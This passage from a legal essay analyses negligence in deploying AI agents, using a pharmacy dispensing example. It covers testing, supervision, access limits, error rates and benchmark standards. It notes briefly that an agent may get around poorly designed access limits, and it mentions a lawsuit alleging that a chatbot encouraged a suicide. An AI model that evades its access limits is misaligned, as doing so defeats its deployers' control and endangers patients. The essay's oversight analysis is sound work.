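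In a state like Iowa, the pharmacy could likewise concede vicarious liability for a clerk's mistake, and the jury would never learn how it had chosen her. The pharmacy probably has no vicarious liability to concede for the AI agent, so its testing records and incident reports would be central to the trial.

### References and trials

A deployer has rough equivalents of references. Vendors supply test results, and many developers publish reports, often called model cards or system cards, on a model's performance and weaknesses. The pharmacy can also talk to other customers. As with an applicant's chosen referees, much of this information comes from people who want the pharmacy to say yes. It also describes performance in general, and a model that does very well on medical exam questions can still misread the faxed forms that one local clinic uses.

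A certificate would not settle the matter either. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions and found that compliance with a technical standard almost never decides a case, and that non-compliance alone rarely proves fault. They expect courts to be especially reluctant to treat AI standards as a safe harbour, because people are writing them with little experience of accidents. A pharmacy that bought a certified agent would have useful evidence of care, but the jury could still ask whether the certificate covered the task the pharmacy gave it.

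The best evidence of fitness is a trial on the task itself, and the pharmacy can test software far more extensively than a person. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 5,000 orders, or 20 times in a year of 100,000 orders. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one in a trial of *n* orders is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. A trial of 500 orders has about a 10 percent chance of exposing the problem, and a trial of 15,000 has about a 95 percent chance. No employer could ask an applicant to fill 15,000 orders before hiring her, but the pharmacy could run the agent on last year's prescriptions and compare its choices with the checked originals.

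The same calculation limits what a patient can prove. If the pharmacy skipped testing altogether, it was probably careless. But if a reasonable test would have covered 500 orders, it would very likely have found nothing, so the failure to test may not have caused her injury. Her claim is stronger if larger trials were cheap, as they often are with software.

A test on old prescriptions cannot reveal every fault. It would not have included the new 50-milligram tablet with the misleading "10" in its name, so a perfect score would not have ruled out that error. A careful pharmacy would add difficult cases of its own, such as smudged forms, unfamiliar brands and children's doses.

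### What a deployer may ask

The law limits how far an employer can investigate a person. In the United States, for example, an employer generally may not ask about an applicant's disabilities before making a job offer. It also may not reject someone because of statistics about his race, even if they appeared to predict accidents. Where a criminal record is at issue, New Jersey's instruction directs jurors to consider what investigation the employer could legally have made. The court in *Yunker* also cited the public interest in giving former offenders another chance.

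None of this protects an AI agent. A pharmacy may reject a model because of the record of other models from the same developer. It can give the model deliberately confusing prescriptions, watch everything it does and discard it after one bad answer, without treating anyone unfairly. If a developer repairs an agent that once poisoned somebody, the pharmacy should ask whether the repair works, but society has no separate interest in the agent's rehabilitation. (Patients still have privacy rights, so the pharmacy has to protect their records when it uses old prescriptions as test material.)

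These differences are a good reason to expect a principal to investigate software more thoroughly than a clerk. They do not require a new legal standard, because reasonable care already depends on what the defendant could readily have found out. An employer may ask little about a clerk out of respect for her rights, but a deployer that asks little about an AI agent usually has no excuse except cost or convenience.

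However, the developer may be the only one who knows that the agent's training data included hardly any handwritten prescriptions, and it may treat that fact as a trade secret. The New Jersey instruction would not require an employer to obtain information by extraordinary means, and a court should apply the same limit to a small pharmacy dealing with a large developer. The pharmacy can still ask whether the agent has been tested on handwriting. If the developer refuses to say, a careful pharmacy would run its own test or keep handwritten orders away from the agent.

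### When the developer updates the model

When a developer replaces the model behind an AI agent but keeps the product's name, the existing test results come from the old model, so a principal can hardly rely on them to judge the new one. A pharmacy would have a similar problem if a staffing agency sent it a new person every few months under the same name, and it had only the first person's references.

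Whether an update counts as hiring a delegate or keeping one on makes little difference in New Jersey, because the employer must use reasonable care either way. The pharmacy can still rely on its earlier evidence about the agent's behaviour if an update only changes the colour of the login screen, but not if it replaces the underlying model. Even if the developer reports that the new model is better on average, it may make mistakes that the old one never made. The pharmacy should therefore treat a change of model as a new hire and repeat its tests before the agent handles real orders. Repeating them might take one night if the pharmacy kept its original test set.

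Some developers change their models without telling customers. A pharmacy can ask for advance notice and for the option of staying on a fixed version. If it can't get either, it could run a small set of test prescriptions every morning and pause the agent when the answers change. Before buying, it could also consider whether the developer has a habit of making unannounced changes, much as an employer might hesitate over a staffing agency that would not say whom it was sending.

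The pharmacy can also make an old trial irrelevant by giving the same agent a new job, for example if it tested the agent on vitamins and then assigns it blood thinners.

### Supervision and access

Texas already has different rules for supervising people and machines in pharmacies. Under *Section 562.109. Automated Pharmacy Systems*, a pharmacist must continuously supervise a mechanical system that dispenses drugs, but need not be at the same site. *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 291.32* requires monthly inspections of the drugs in such a system, control over who can use it, and proper staff training. When a human technician enters prescriptions under a pharmacist's electronic supervision, *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 291.153* requires the pharmacist to verify the data before its release to the system.

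The rules for machines are mostly about maintenance and security, while the rule for technicians is about checking their work. An AI agent that reads a doctor's letter and chooses a tablet is a machine doing the technician's job. Monthly inspections of the storage bins would not catch its mistakes. The rule for technicians therefore seems the better model for supervising it, at least until the pharmacy has good evidence of how it performs.

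Checking a sample of orders takes less work than checking them all, but it is much better at revealing a change in the agent's error rate than at catching individual mistakes. If a pharmacist checks a random tenth of the orders and the agent makes 20 dangerous mistakes a year, she will see about two of them, and the other 18 will go out. If an update caused the agent to make ten times as many dangerous mistakes, she would start to see one every two or three weeks. To trace the cause, she would need logs of what the agent read, what it did and which version of the model was running.

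Limits on access apply even when no one is watching. The pharmacy can prevent its AI agent from releasing opioids, changing a patient's record or spending more than $200. It could set similar limits for a clerk, but she might persuade a colleague to lend her a password, and she could reasonably resent rules that implied she was a thief. An AI agent may also find a way around a badly designed limit, so the pharmacy has to test the limits as well as the agent.

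A related basis for liability is negligent entrustment, which means supplying a potentially dangerous thing to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The doctrine fits a manager who gives an untrained temporary worker control of the AI agent and lets him switch off its warnings. It is harder to apply when the manager gives the agent itself access to opioids, because the doctrine concerns things supplied to people.

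The comparison with lending a car to a friend is still useful. Neither the car nor the friend is especially dangerous alone, but the lender is careless in bringing them together. Similarly, an AI agent that sometimes misreads numbers may be harmless when it sorts invoices but dangerous when it can dispense opioids. In *DiCosala*, Handler noted that courts often require greater care with dangerous things and around children. On that reasoning, a pharmacy should be more cautious about giving an agent access to opioids than to cough sweets, whichever of the two claims the patient brings.

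### How much a human checker can catch

Many firms will answer concerns about an AI agent by having a person approve its work. If about one order in 5,000 is dangerous, a pharmacist who reviews 400 orders a day would see a dangerous one roughly every twelve working days. Each approval might be easy, but it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

People are bad at monitoring a system that normally works and then taking over quickly when it fails. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) discusses this problem in partly automated cars. Medicine has the related problem of "alert fatigue". Software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations has often produced so many unnecessary warnings that doctors ignore them or turn them off, and the software records that they did so.

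Selbst sees two ways to apply negligence law to a person who supervises an AI system. A court could demand extraordinary attention from anyone who takes on that job, or it could accept that a reasonable person cannot do what the average person cannot. The strict reading would discourage people from using the technology, while the lenient one would leave more injured people without compensation.

The strict reading can also put the blame on the wrong person. Selbst borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and the safety driver later faced a charge of criminal negligence. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to people outside it.

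On the lenient reading, the pharmacist behaved reasonably in missing the dangerous order, so the pharmacy has no carelessness by the pharmacist to answer for. But the patient should then be able to argue that managers were careless in giving the pharmacist a task that people predictably fail at. The managers chose the number of orders, the time allowed for each and the design of the screen, and they could have learned about alert fatigue from research that goes back well over a decade.

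Some errors are hard to detect, even for an alert checker. Selbst gives the example of a doctor whose AI tool suggests a rare diagnosis she had not considered. She often has no principled way to decide whether the tool is wrong, because its purpose is to find patterns that people miss. If using the tool was reasonable, she cannot be negligent for missing an error that no human could detect. Selbst concludes that whether she acted reasonably must then depend on the decision to use AI, which is a question of selection.

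That conclusion is convincing for an agent that recommends personalised doses, but less so for one that picks the tablets a doctor has prescribed, because anyone can compare the strength on the box with the strength on the prescription. A pharmacy that limits its agent to picking prescribed tablets can check the agent's work much more effectively, using either a person or a simple program.

Better design can also help a checker. Selbst describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, probably because those patients noticed breathing problems early and received urgent treatment, but treating them as safe would have been dangerous. Researchers spotted the problem because they had built the model to show how it used each piece of information. Experience can help too. Staff at Duke University's hospitals gradually developed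 an intuition for a system that detected sepsis, though such experience may lose much of its value when an update changes how the system behaves.

Most of this evidence concerns cars and tools that advise doctors, and alert fatigue also affects ordinary software. The evidence does not measure how well a person can supervise an AI agent that takes dozens of steps before anyone looks. There is little reason to expect this to be easier, so a deployer should test whether its own checkers catch errors. The pharmacy could add fictitious prescriptions with deliberate errors to the approval queue, stop them before dispatch and count how many the pharmacist catches. If she catches six in ten, managers can no longer assume that a parcel is safe because she approved it.

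### The rules for lawyers

Lawyers faced these questions earlier than most other professionals, partly because of the invented citations in cases like *Mata v. Avianca*. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who supervises nonlawyers, such as paralegals, must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is compatible with her own professional duties. She is responsible for their misconduct if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

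UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* notes that the Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI also covers supervision. Lawyers may draw on someone else's understanding of the technology but must keep up as it changes, according to Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*. Briefpoint's summary of the opinion says managers must also set clear policies on AI and train their staff.

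The amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts need not reread them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller batch against the contracts and found them accurate. This is similar to an employee's trial period, and it is sensible as long as the batch is large enough. A tool that misses an important clause in one contract out of 200 would pass a test on 20 contracts about nine times in ten, even if the lawyer checked every summary correctly.

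The lawyers' rules are a good model for deployers in one respect, because they make someone with the necessary expertise responsible for the work, and she cannot meet that responsibility by citing the tool's reputation. The rules are harder to copy where the work takes longer to check. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but a hospital may not be able to tell for months whether an AI agent recommended the right treatment.

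### Keeping an agent running after a warning

According to a Florida court that Lansing quotes in *Yunker*, an employer that learns an employee is unfit can investigate, dismiss him or move him to other work. A deployer can similarly investigate a fault in its agent, switch the agent off, return to an earlier version or restrict the agent to tasks that the fault does not affect.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares companies that deploy AI agents with parents who learn that their child has been bullying someone online. A court held that such parents have a continuing duty to supervise the child, and Hilbert thinks the same principle applies to companies whose AI agents begin to cause harm. If anything, the comparison understates the companies' duty, because unlike parents, they can replace the agent or suspend it while they investigate.

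Suppose the developer emails its customers on Monday to say that the agent sometimes drops decimal points, turning 2.5 milligrams into 25. The pharmacy does nothing until Friday, and on Wednesday a patient takes ten times her dose. If the warning had been about a clerk, the managers might have needed a few days to hear her side and check her work before suspending her. With the agent, they could have sent every prescription containing a decimal point to a pharmacist within the hour, so waiting until Friday seems unreasonable.

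Switching off the whole system is not always right, because patients who miss their heart medicine when the pharmacy stops dispensing can also end up in hospital. The narrower restriction would have prevented the overdose without that risk. If the developer's warning had been too vague to show which orders were affected, the pharmacy could have had a pharmacist check every order for a few days.

A principal can pause an agent only if it has enough people to do the work. A pharmacy that dismissed all its clerks when it bought the agent may be unable to pause it without closing. Managers will then be tempted to treat each warning as less serious than it is. A court could fairly find that the pharmacy should have arranged a fallback, such as a few trained staff or an agreement with another pharmacy, before it came to depend on the agent.

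## What a known error rate changes

Even an AI agent that performs as its developer promised will injure some patients, and its deployer may know roughly how many. Suppose the pharmacy's clerks have an error rate of 4 harmful mistakes per 10,000 orders, and its AI agent has a rate of 2 per 10,000. If each site fills 100,000 orders a year, the clerks injure about 40 patients and the agent about 20.

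Some people will still think that the pharmacy behaves worse at the second site, because it installed the agent knowing that it would make 20 mistakes a year, whereas a clerk only might make one. If they are right, a firm can become more blameworthy by halving the number of people it hurts.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Negligence law does not require anyone to eliminate risk. Courts weigh a range of considerations when they decide whether a company was careful enough, as Lawfare explains. The best-known way to organise them is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man responsible for it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Under the formula,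 omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Few precautions work every time, so the calculation should count only the harm the precaution would prevent. Suppose the average injury costs $10,000, and the pharmacy could pay someone $1 per order for a second check that catches 75 percent of harmful errors.

| Delegate | Harmful errors per 10,000 orders | Expected loss per order | Loss the check prevents per order | Is the $1 check due? |
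|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 4 | $4.00 | $3.00 | Yes |
| AI agent | 2 | $2.00 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Improved AI agent | 1 | $1.00 | $0.75 | No |

The check is worth its cost at any error rate above about 1.33 per 10,000. At the AI site it would cost $100,000 a year and prevent 15 injuries that would cost $150,000. A pharmacy that skips it is negligent under the formula, and can't defend itself on the ground that its agent is twice as safe as its clerks. Each of the 20 injured patients can also argue that the check would more likely than not have prevented her injury, because it had a 75 percent chance of catching the error. If a court accepts that figure as proof of causation, the pharmacy pays all 20, including the five or so whose injuries the check would not have prevented.

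If the pharmacy adds the check, about five patients a year will still get hurt. Another check of the same kind would prevent only about $0.38 of loss per order, so the formula does not require it. The pharmacy can then predict five injuries a year and owe nothing for them in negligence. At the clerks' site, about ten injuries would remain, and a further check would not be worth its cost there either, but the pharmacy is vicariously liable for any of them that a clerk carelessly caused.

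Checking some orders can also be worthwhile even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking all of them. Suppose the improved agent makes ten harmful errors a year, and six of them involve handwritten prescriptions, which are only a tenth of the orders. Checking just the handwritten ones would cost $10,000 and prevent $45,000 of harm. So the "No" in the last row means only that the pharmacy need not check every order.

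Jurors don't usually do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they instead consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is better for testing an argument about care than for predicting a verdict, particularly since someone has to put a dollar figure on a stranger's injury.

### When no precaution is good enough

Now suppose that the agent errs in 20 of every 10,000 orders, and nobody knows how to improve it. The check would reduce that to 5 errors, while clerks with the same check would make 1. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, argues that negligence law doesn't help here, because negligence requires a failure to take some precaution and none is missing.

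Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong, because a court can treat the decision to go ahead as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket on a particular ground created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Both cases support Ramakrishnan, whose point applies to a deployer at least as well as to a developer, since the pharmacy could have kept its clerks.

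Using the agent instead of clerks adds $4 of expected harm per order, even with the check. Under the Hand formula, using it is negligent if it saves the pharmacy $3 per order but allowed if it saves $6, even though five times as many patients will get hurt and the savings go to the pharmacy. A jury that heard this explanation might well reject it and award punitive damages. The formula treats a dollar saved by the pharmacy as equal to a dollar of harm to a patient, and many people will doubt, with good reason, that this is what reasonable care means.

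### Whether knowing the rate amounts to intending the harm

The accusation that the pharmacy knowingly injures 20 people a year has some basis in tort law, where people can intend a result they did not want. Ayres and Balkin quote a rule from the second *Restatement of Torts* under which someone who acts knowing that a consequence is substantially certain counts as having desired it.

In the standard case, *Garratt v. Dailey*, a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. According to Justia's *Torts Cases Outline*, he had to be substantially certain that contact would follow to be liable, and creating a risk of contact was not enough.

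If mistakes at the AI site occur independently and the pharmacy expects 20 injuries a year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻²⁰, or roughly 1 in 500 million. The pharmacy is therefore virtually certain that it will injure somebody. If that certainty satisfies the rule, all 20 injuries are intentional.

But the pharmacy expects 40 injuries from the clerks, so it is even more certain that they will injure somebody. The argument therefore can't show that deploying the agent is worse than employing the clerks. It would also make every large employer an intentional wrongdoer, including hospitals, bus companies and builders of tall buildings.

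The argument also makes intention depend on the size of the business. A village pharmacy that fills 1,000 orders a year with the same agent has about an 18 percent chance of injuring someone in any given year, so it would not be substantially certain of injuring anyone that year. Over 25 years, the chance would be over 99 percent. It would be odd if the village pharmacist became an intentional wrongdoer by staying in business, since every patient at either pharmacy faces the same risk, 2 in 10,000.

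The American Law Institute's third restatement of torts avoids this result by suggesting that the rule should apply only when the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group within a limited area. Kenneth Simons (2012) defends a similar view in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*. He distinguishes knowing that an activity will eventually hurt somebody from knowing that an act will hurt a particular person, and argues that the first kind, statistical knowledge, is usually much less culpable. A contractor who starts a long tunnel may be able to predict from past projects that a worker will die, but we don't think of the contractor as a killer if the site is as safe as it reasonably can be.

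This seems right for the pharmacy. If it is reasonable to send one order through the agent at a risk of 2 in 10,000, sending 100,000 orders at the same risk does not become an attack on the patients. But a pharmacy's size does affect which precautions it must take. A dose-checking program that costs $50,000 a year and catches 75 percent of errors would prevent $150,000 of harm at the large pharmacy but only $1,500 in the village, so only the large pharmacy has to buy it.

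Statistical knowledge can become knowledge about a particular person, though. Suppose the pharmacy discovers that its agent misreads nearly every form from one small clinic, and the managers let the next form through anyway. They know that a specific patient will almost certainly get the wrong tablets. If they also know that the tablets will hurt her, a court could plausibly call the injury intentional, even if the agent's overall error rate is only 2 in 10,000.

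### Clerks have error rates too

The contrast between a person who "might" err and a machine that "will" err depends partly on nobody having counted the person's mistakes. In some professions, researchers have counted something close to them. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) found that about 1 percent of American doctors accounted for 32 percent of paid malpractice claims over ten years. Doctors with several paid claims were also much more likely to have another. Paid claims are a rough measure of error, since many injured patients never sue, and a brain surgeon attracts more claims than a dermatologist of equal skill. But a hospital that hires a doctor with four paid claims can hardly say that it is taking the same risk as other hospitals.

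According to Ramakrishnan, courts already consider overall accident rates when someone sues an employer for careless hiring or supervision. He adds that they don't need to understand the inside of an AI model to do this, just as they don't need to understand an employee's brain.

One clerk's error rate is much harder to measure than one agent's. A clerk who fills 10,000 orders a year is expected to make about four harmful mistakes. If she makes eight, she may be careless, or she may have had a bad year. Among ten equally good clerks, the chance that at least one will make eight or more in a year is about 40 percent, so dismissing her on that evidence would often be unfair. The agent fills ten times as many orders, so its record gives a better estimate of its error rate.

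The pharmacy therefore knows the agent's error rate better than it knows any one clerk's. This gives managers more chances to act, and they deserve criticism if they waste them, but it is not a reason to think they did something worse by choosing the agent.

### When a better record makes the agent compulsory

A known error rate can also count against a pharmacy that keeps its clerks. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once machine-learning systems are demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will make using them the standard of care. At the pharmacy, the agent would cause 20 fewer injuries a year than the clerks, or five fewer if both sites had the second check. Under the Hand formula, a pharmacy with the check at both sites should switch to the agent if doing so adds less than $50,000 a year to its costs.

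The prediction is plausible for a task as uniform as matching tablets to prescriptions. It is less convincing for medical diagnosis, because a doctor can't decide what to do for a particular patient from an average alone. A system that outperforms most doctors overall may be worse on children or on patients with incomplete records, so a careful doctor could have good reasons to ignore it. She should not be considered negligent merely because she declined to follow software with a better average than hers.

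### A bar that moves with the industry

To use the Hand formula, the patient has to identify a precaution that the pharmacy should have taken. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a test that would not require this. An AI system would count as negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems that do the same kind of work.

He combines humans and AI systems into one benchmark. Humans alone would set too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks, and many fields have too few AI systems to form a meaningful benchmark of their own.

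Suppose humans handle 80 percent of the industry's orders and err in 4 of every 10,000, while AI agents handle the other 20 percent and err in 2 of every 10,000. The bar is then the average error rate, 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2, or 3.6 per 10,000. If AI agents later handle 80 percent of the orders, the bar drops to 2.4. An agent that consistently errs in 3 of every 10,000 orders passes at first but later fails.

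A moving bar is attractive because a pharmacy shouldn't be able to rely indefinitely on having once been better than a tired clerk. But Diamantis seems too optimistic in believing that his test would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. When the bar is at 2.4, an agent at 3 still makes patients safer if it replaces clerks at 4, but less safe if it replaces another agent at 2. Comparing the agent with the industry average doesn't distinguish these cases. The damage may be limited, because a pharmacy that pays for the agent's 30 injuries might still pay less than it would for the clerks' 40.

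In an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis applied the test to a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone. He confirmed that even then the company would not be liable if the AI caused fewer accidents than the current baseline.

The pharmacy's agent, with an error rate of 2, easily passes a bar of 3.6, so its 20 injured patients get nothing, even though the $1 check would have protected 15 of them. If every competitor added the check, the bar would fall to 0.9 and the agent would fail, but until then no pharmacy has much reason to add it first. In negligence cases, courts normally guard against this by refusing to let a whole industry set its own standard.

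The pharmacy also can't use an average to excuse a clerk's error. If a clerk fills 50,000 orders perfectly and then carelessly skips a scan, the pharmacy must compensate the injured patient. If an agent had the same record, the pharmacy would owe nothing. Diamantis's test can also be harsher than the employer's rule, because a pharmacy whose agent has an error rate just above the test's limit would pay even for errors that a careful clerk would have made. A small increase in the error rate can therefore greatly increase what the pharmacy owes. At 3.5 errors per 10,000 orders, it pays nothing for 35 injuries, but at 3.7 it pays $370,000 for 37.

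The combined rate would work better as evidence. If an agent's rate were above the bar, the patient would have a strong reason to say that the pharmacy was careless, and the pharmacy would have to explain itself. A rate below the bar would help the pharmacy, but the patient could still point to the missing check.

### Choosing what to compare

Ramakrishnan has more basic doubts about judging AI by any statistical baseline. One is that the comparison can become circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. If a court compares the model's error rate with those doctors' error rate, it is mostly comparing the model with itself, and the model will never look negligent.

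If humans err at rate *h*, and a single AI agent that does a share *s* of the work errs at rate *a*, the combined standard allows an error rate of (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*. The gap between that and the agent's own rate is (1 − *s*)(*h* − *a*). As long as humans still do some of the work unaided, the agent passes whenever it errs less often than they do, whatever its share. The combined standard is then the same as the comparison with humans that Diamantis considers too lenient. If no unaided humans remain, the gap is zero and the agent can't fail. The standard works as he intends only where several different agents compete. A legislature could set the human error rate from before automation as a minimum standard, but that benchmark would never become more demanding.

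Ramakrishnan's other objection is that there is often nothing sensible to compare an AI system with. He imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. No group of humans does that job. The assistant could be compared with other AI systems, but he thinks there is no principled way to choose which ones. The comparison could include, for example, only models of the same design, only those doing the same tasks, or whole systems including the software around the model.

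This is a serious problem for general assistants and a smaller one for dispensing, where people have done the same well-defined job for a long time. But even pharmacies are not always comparable with each other. Suppose every pharmacy errs in 10 of every 10,000 handwritten orders and 1 of every 10,000 electronic ones, and a fifth of all orders are handwritten. The industry average is then 2.8 errors per 10,000 orders. A pharmacy that serves rural clinics, and whose orders are half handwritten, will have a rate of 5.5 even though it is as good as the others at each kind of order. Without an adjustment for its mix of orders, it would fail a comparison with the average, and it could pass by turning the rural clinics away.

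Chance also affects whether an agent passes. If the bar is 2.4, an agent whose true rate is 3 has about a 16 percent chance of passing after 100,000 orders, and an agent whose true rate is 2 has about the same chance of failing. A pharmacy with only 10,000 orders would learn very little from its own count. Any standard that relies on error rates therefore needs figures from many deployers, who must be willing to collect them.

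### The incentive not to measure

Ramakrishnan observes that companies with potentially dangerous products often have reason to avoid testing them. Bad results can damage a company's reputation. In a lawsuit, they can help the injured person prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Regulators can demand information from makers of cars and chemicals, but he sees no comparable regime for AI development. His argument concerns developers, but it applies equally well to a pharmacy manager deciding whether to keep a spreadsheet of the agent's mistakes.

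The first lawsuits over AI models suggest that testing can also protect a company by giving it evidence to cite in its defense. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly before and after its release.

The Hand formula can also show when a pharmacy should have tested its agent. Suppose a test costs $20,000. The pharmacy believes the error rate is 2 per 10,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 20. At that higher rate, the agent would injure another 180 patients a year, a loss of $1.8 million. A 10 percent chance of avoiding that loss is worth $180,000, so skipping the test is plainly negligent.

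A patient who proves this still has to show that the test would have prevented her injury, which is difficult if there are no results because the pharmacy neglected to test. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman fell fatally ill after taking twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Applying this reasoning to untested agents would remove much of the benefit of not testing them.

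A careful deployer should also be more cautious when it doesn't know its agent's error rate. A pharmacy that has established a rate of 1 error per 10,000 orders can stop checking every order, because each check costs $1 and prevents only $0.75 of expected harm. A pharmacy that has done no tests might think there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is 1 per 10,000 and a 5 percent chance that it is 20. Its expected rate is then 1.95, so each check prevents about $1.46 of harm and is worth the cost. If courts required checks in such cases, measuring the agent could save the pharmacy up to $100,000 a year, which would be a much better incentive than urging it to be transparent.

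Strict liability, or liability without fault, would help only partly. The pharmacy would have to pay whether or not it knew its error rate, so a bad test result would do it less harm. But evidence that it knew could still increase the damages, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation even more dangerous to a company. A developer might release its model in a form that leaves no usage logs, because victims of a cyberattack could then rarely prove which model the attacker had used. In a negligence case, a court could hold that choice against the developer. The worry about hidden causation seems weaker for the pharmacy, because its patient has a labelled bottle showing where her tablets came from.

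Another approach is to collect reports outside the courts. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) set out seven dimensions for designing a reporting system, including its policy goal. They count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Including these near misses would help with the problem of small numbers. A pharmacist, for example, may catch several wrong doses for every one that reaches a patient.

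Firms will report more if the reports can't be used against them, but secrecy could leave injured patients without evidence. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 strikes a compromise by keeping certain safety reports out of lawsuits while leaving the original medical records available. A similar rule for AI agents could protect the pharmacy's analysis of a near miss and still give the patient the logs of her order.

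A deployer's ignorance should sometimes count in its favor. A clinic that fills 2,000 orders a year with the agent would expect a harmful error less than once in two years, so it could not work out the error rate by counting. If it asked the developer, was given a credible-looking figure of 1 in 10,000, and had no way of knowing that the developer had hidden a rate of 20 in 10,000, it is hard to see what more it should have done. A chain that fills a million orders a year would not have this excuse, because about 2,000 of its patients would be injured every year at the hidden rate and it would only have had to count them.

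## How the errors of AI agents differ from those of employees

Counting injuries reveals an agent's error rate only if the injuries occur fairly steadily. Suppose a pharmacy can choose between two AI agents, each of which would injure 20 patients a year on average. Agent A makes unrelated mistakes on unrelated orders. Agent B has a one in ten chance each year of developing a fault that injures 200 patients before anyone stops it, and otherwise works perfectly.

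Agent A's yearly total has a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of √20, or about 4.5, so it injures between 11 and 29 patients in most years. Agent B's standard deviation is 200 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 60. It injures nobody in nine years out of ten, and it has a 59 percent chance of injuring nobody for five years in a row. A manager who compared the two records after five such years would probably prefer Agent B.

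The agents have the same error rate but different error profiles. A delegate's error profile is how often it makes mistakes, how severe they are, how much they cluster and how easy they are to detect.

### How clerks go wrong

Pharmacy staff make many small mistakes. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* cites a 2024 analysis that pooled 62 studies and put the worldwide dispensing error rate at 1.6 percent. The individual studies ranged from 0 to 33 percent, largely because they counted errors against different totals. Swedish pharmacies must by law report their errors, yet *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* puts the number of reports at only about 15 per 100,000 items in December 2007. The settings differ, but a hundredfold gap suggests that staff fail to notice or report most of their mistakes.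 A pharmacy that compares its clerks' incident book with its agent's complete log will therefore make the clerks look more accurate than they are.

Employees often blame their errors on their surroundings. Pharmacists in *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a review of earlier studies, complained about a bell ringing at the till, customers standing in front of the workbench and medicines that had moved to a new shelf. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, a third of pharmacists reported being involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and they attributed most of the problems to workload. The evidence on workload is mixed. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, a study at a Chinese hospital, found no close link between how much doctors prescribed and how often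 they erred. The error rate was low at the start of the morning shift, possibly because the doctors were less tired.

Mistakes with these causes are mostly isolated. A ringing bell distracts one clerk from one order. A moved shelf can mislead all the staff at once, but probably only until they get used to its new place.

### Different results from the same task

An AI agent may succeed at a task and then fail at the same task an hour later. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. Most were research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 were customer service jobs such as refunds and cancellations. The paper scores consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one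 that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Every model was modestly consistent, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever they could. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Oddly, the same agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for the same problem in much easier tasks. They wrote 544 short questions, in 136 groups of four close variants, and put every question to 18 models six times. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when the test required four correct answers to each of the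 four variants in a group, or 16 in all.

If a model that is right 97 percent of the time erred at random, it would get all 16 right about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because many failures fall on the same questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A deployer can find a consistent failure by trying the right question once, but can easily miss an intermittent one that later appears in use.

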